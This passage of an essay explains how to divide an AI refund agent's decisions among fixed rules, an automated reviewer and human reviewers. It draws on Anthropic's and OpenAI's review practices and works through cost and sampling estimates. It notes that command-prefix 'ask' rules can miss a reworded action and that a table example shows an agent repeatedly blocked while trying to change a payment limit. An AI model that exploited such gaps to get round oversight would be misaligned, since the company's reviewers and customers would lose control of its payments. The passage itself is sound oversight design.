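A second classifier can trigger review by another person even when the rating doesn't require it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. Other factors, including better models, may have contributed. The team can also switch off a faulty feature within moments and releases changes to its own staff first, neither of which a company can do with a payment.

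In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton writes that the company's engineers set the intent and own the final approval, while Claude writes about 80% of the merged code. That description doesn't quite fit the lowest tier, where a person may own a change that nobody has approved. This seems a sensible trade-off for a correction to a help page.

The same approach would divide the refund agent's work like this:

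| Kind of decision | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule can settle it | Ordinary software | Refunding a double payment that Stripe's records confirm |
| Little harm, and easy to put right | Automated reviewer | Adding a note to a customer's internal record |
| Serious, and hard to undo | A person, whatever the automated reviewer concludes | Refunding $4,200 to a new account |
| Nobody has clearly asked for it | The person who set the task | Treating a price rise as an overcharge |
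| The reviewer keeps blocking the agent | A person | Three refused attempts to change a payment limit |

Fixed rules have to send serious cases to a person before the automated reviewer sees them. Otherwise the reviewer could misjudge a serious request and the person would never see it. Claude Code lets users write such "ask" rules, which always produce a prompt, even in auto mode. These rules match the start of a command, so they may miss the same action written differently. For payments, the check therefore belongs in the program that holds the Stripe credential. OpenAI (2026) uses a similar mixture for its own staff, with fixed lists of permitted and forbidden websites, Auto-review for requests in between, and logs that its security team can examine afterwards.

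Having a person check what the automated reviewer approves is worthwhile only if she catches enough of its misses to justify her time. For the $20,000 action, a reviewer with a catch rate of 83% leaves an average loss of $17. A person who stops half of what the reviewer misses prevents $8.50 of that loss, and her time costs $5. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that the classifier had missed, and at that rate she would prevent 85 cents. Showing her only the command that the reviewer saw would therefore add very little. She needs evidence that it didn't have, such as the sales contract or her memory of the October price rise.

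Suppose the company grows until its agents propose 20,000 refunds a month. Fixed rules settle the 70% that are double payments, which leaves 6,000. The manager would need 120 hours to check these at 72 seconds each, but she has only 20. If an automated reviewer clears 5,500 and sends her the 500 that are large, unusual or unclear, she can check those properly in ten hours.

She should spend the other ten hours checking a random 500 of the refunds the reviewer cleared, before the money goes out. If she finds no mistakes, and assuming she would have recognised any, the company can be about 95% confident that at most 0.6% of the cleared refunds (33 of the 5,500) are wrong. If she finds several mistakes with the same cause, the company can hold every refund of that kind and correct the reviewer's instructions before the next batch.
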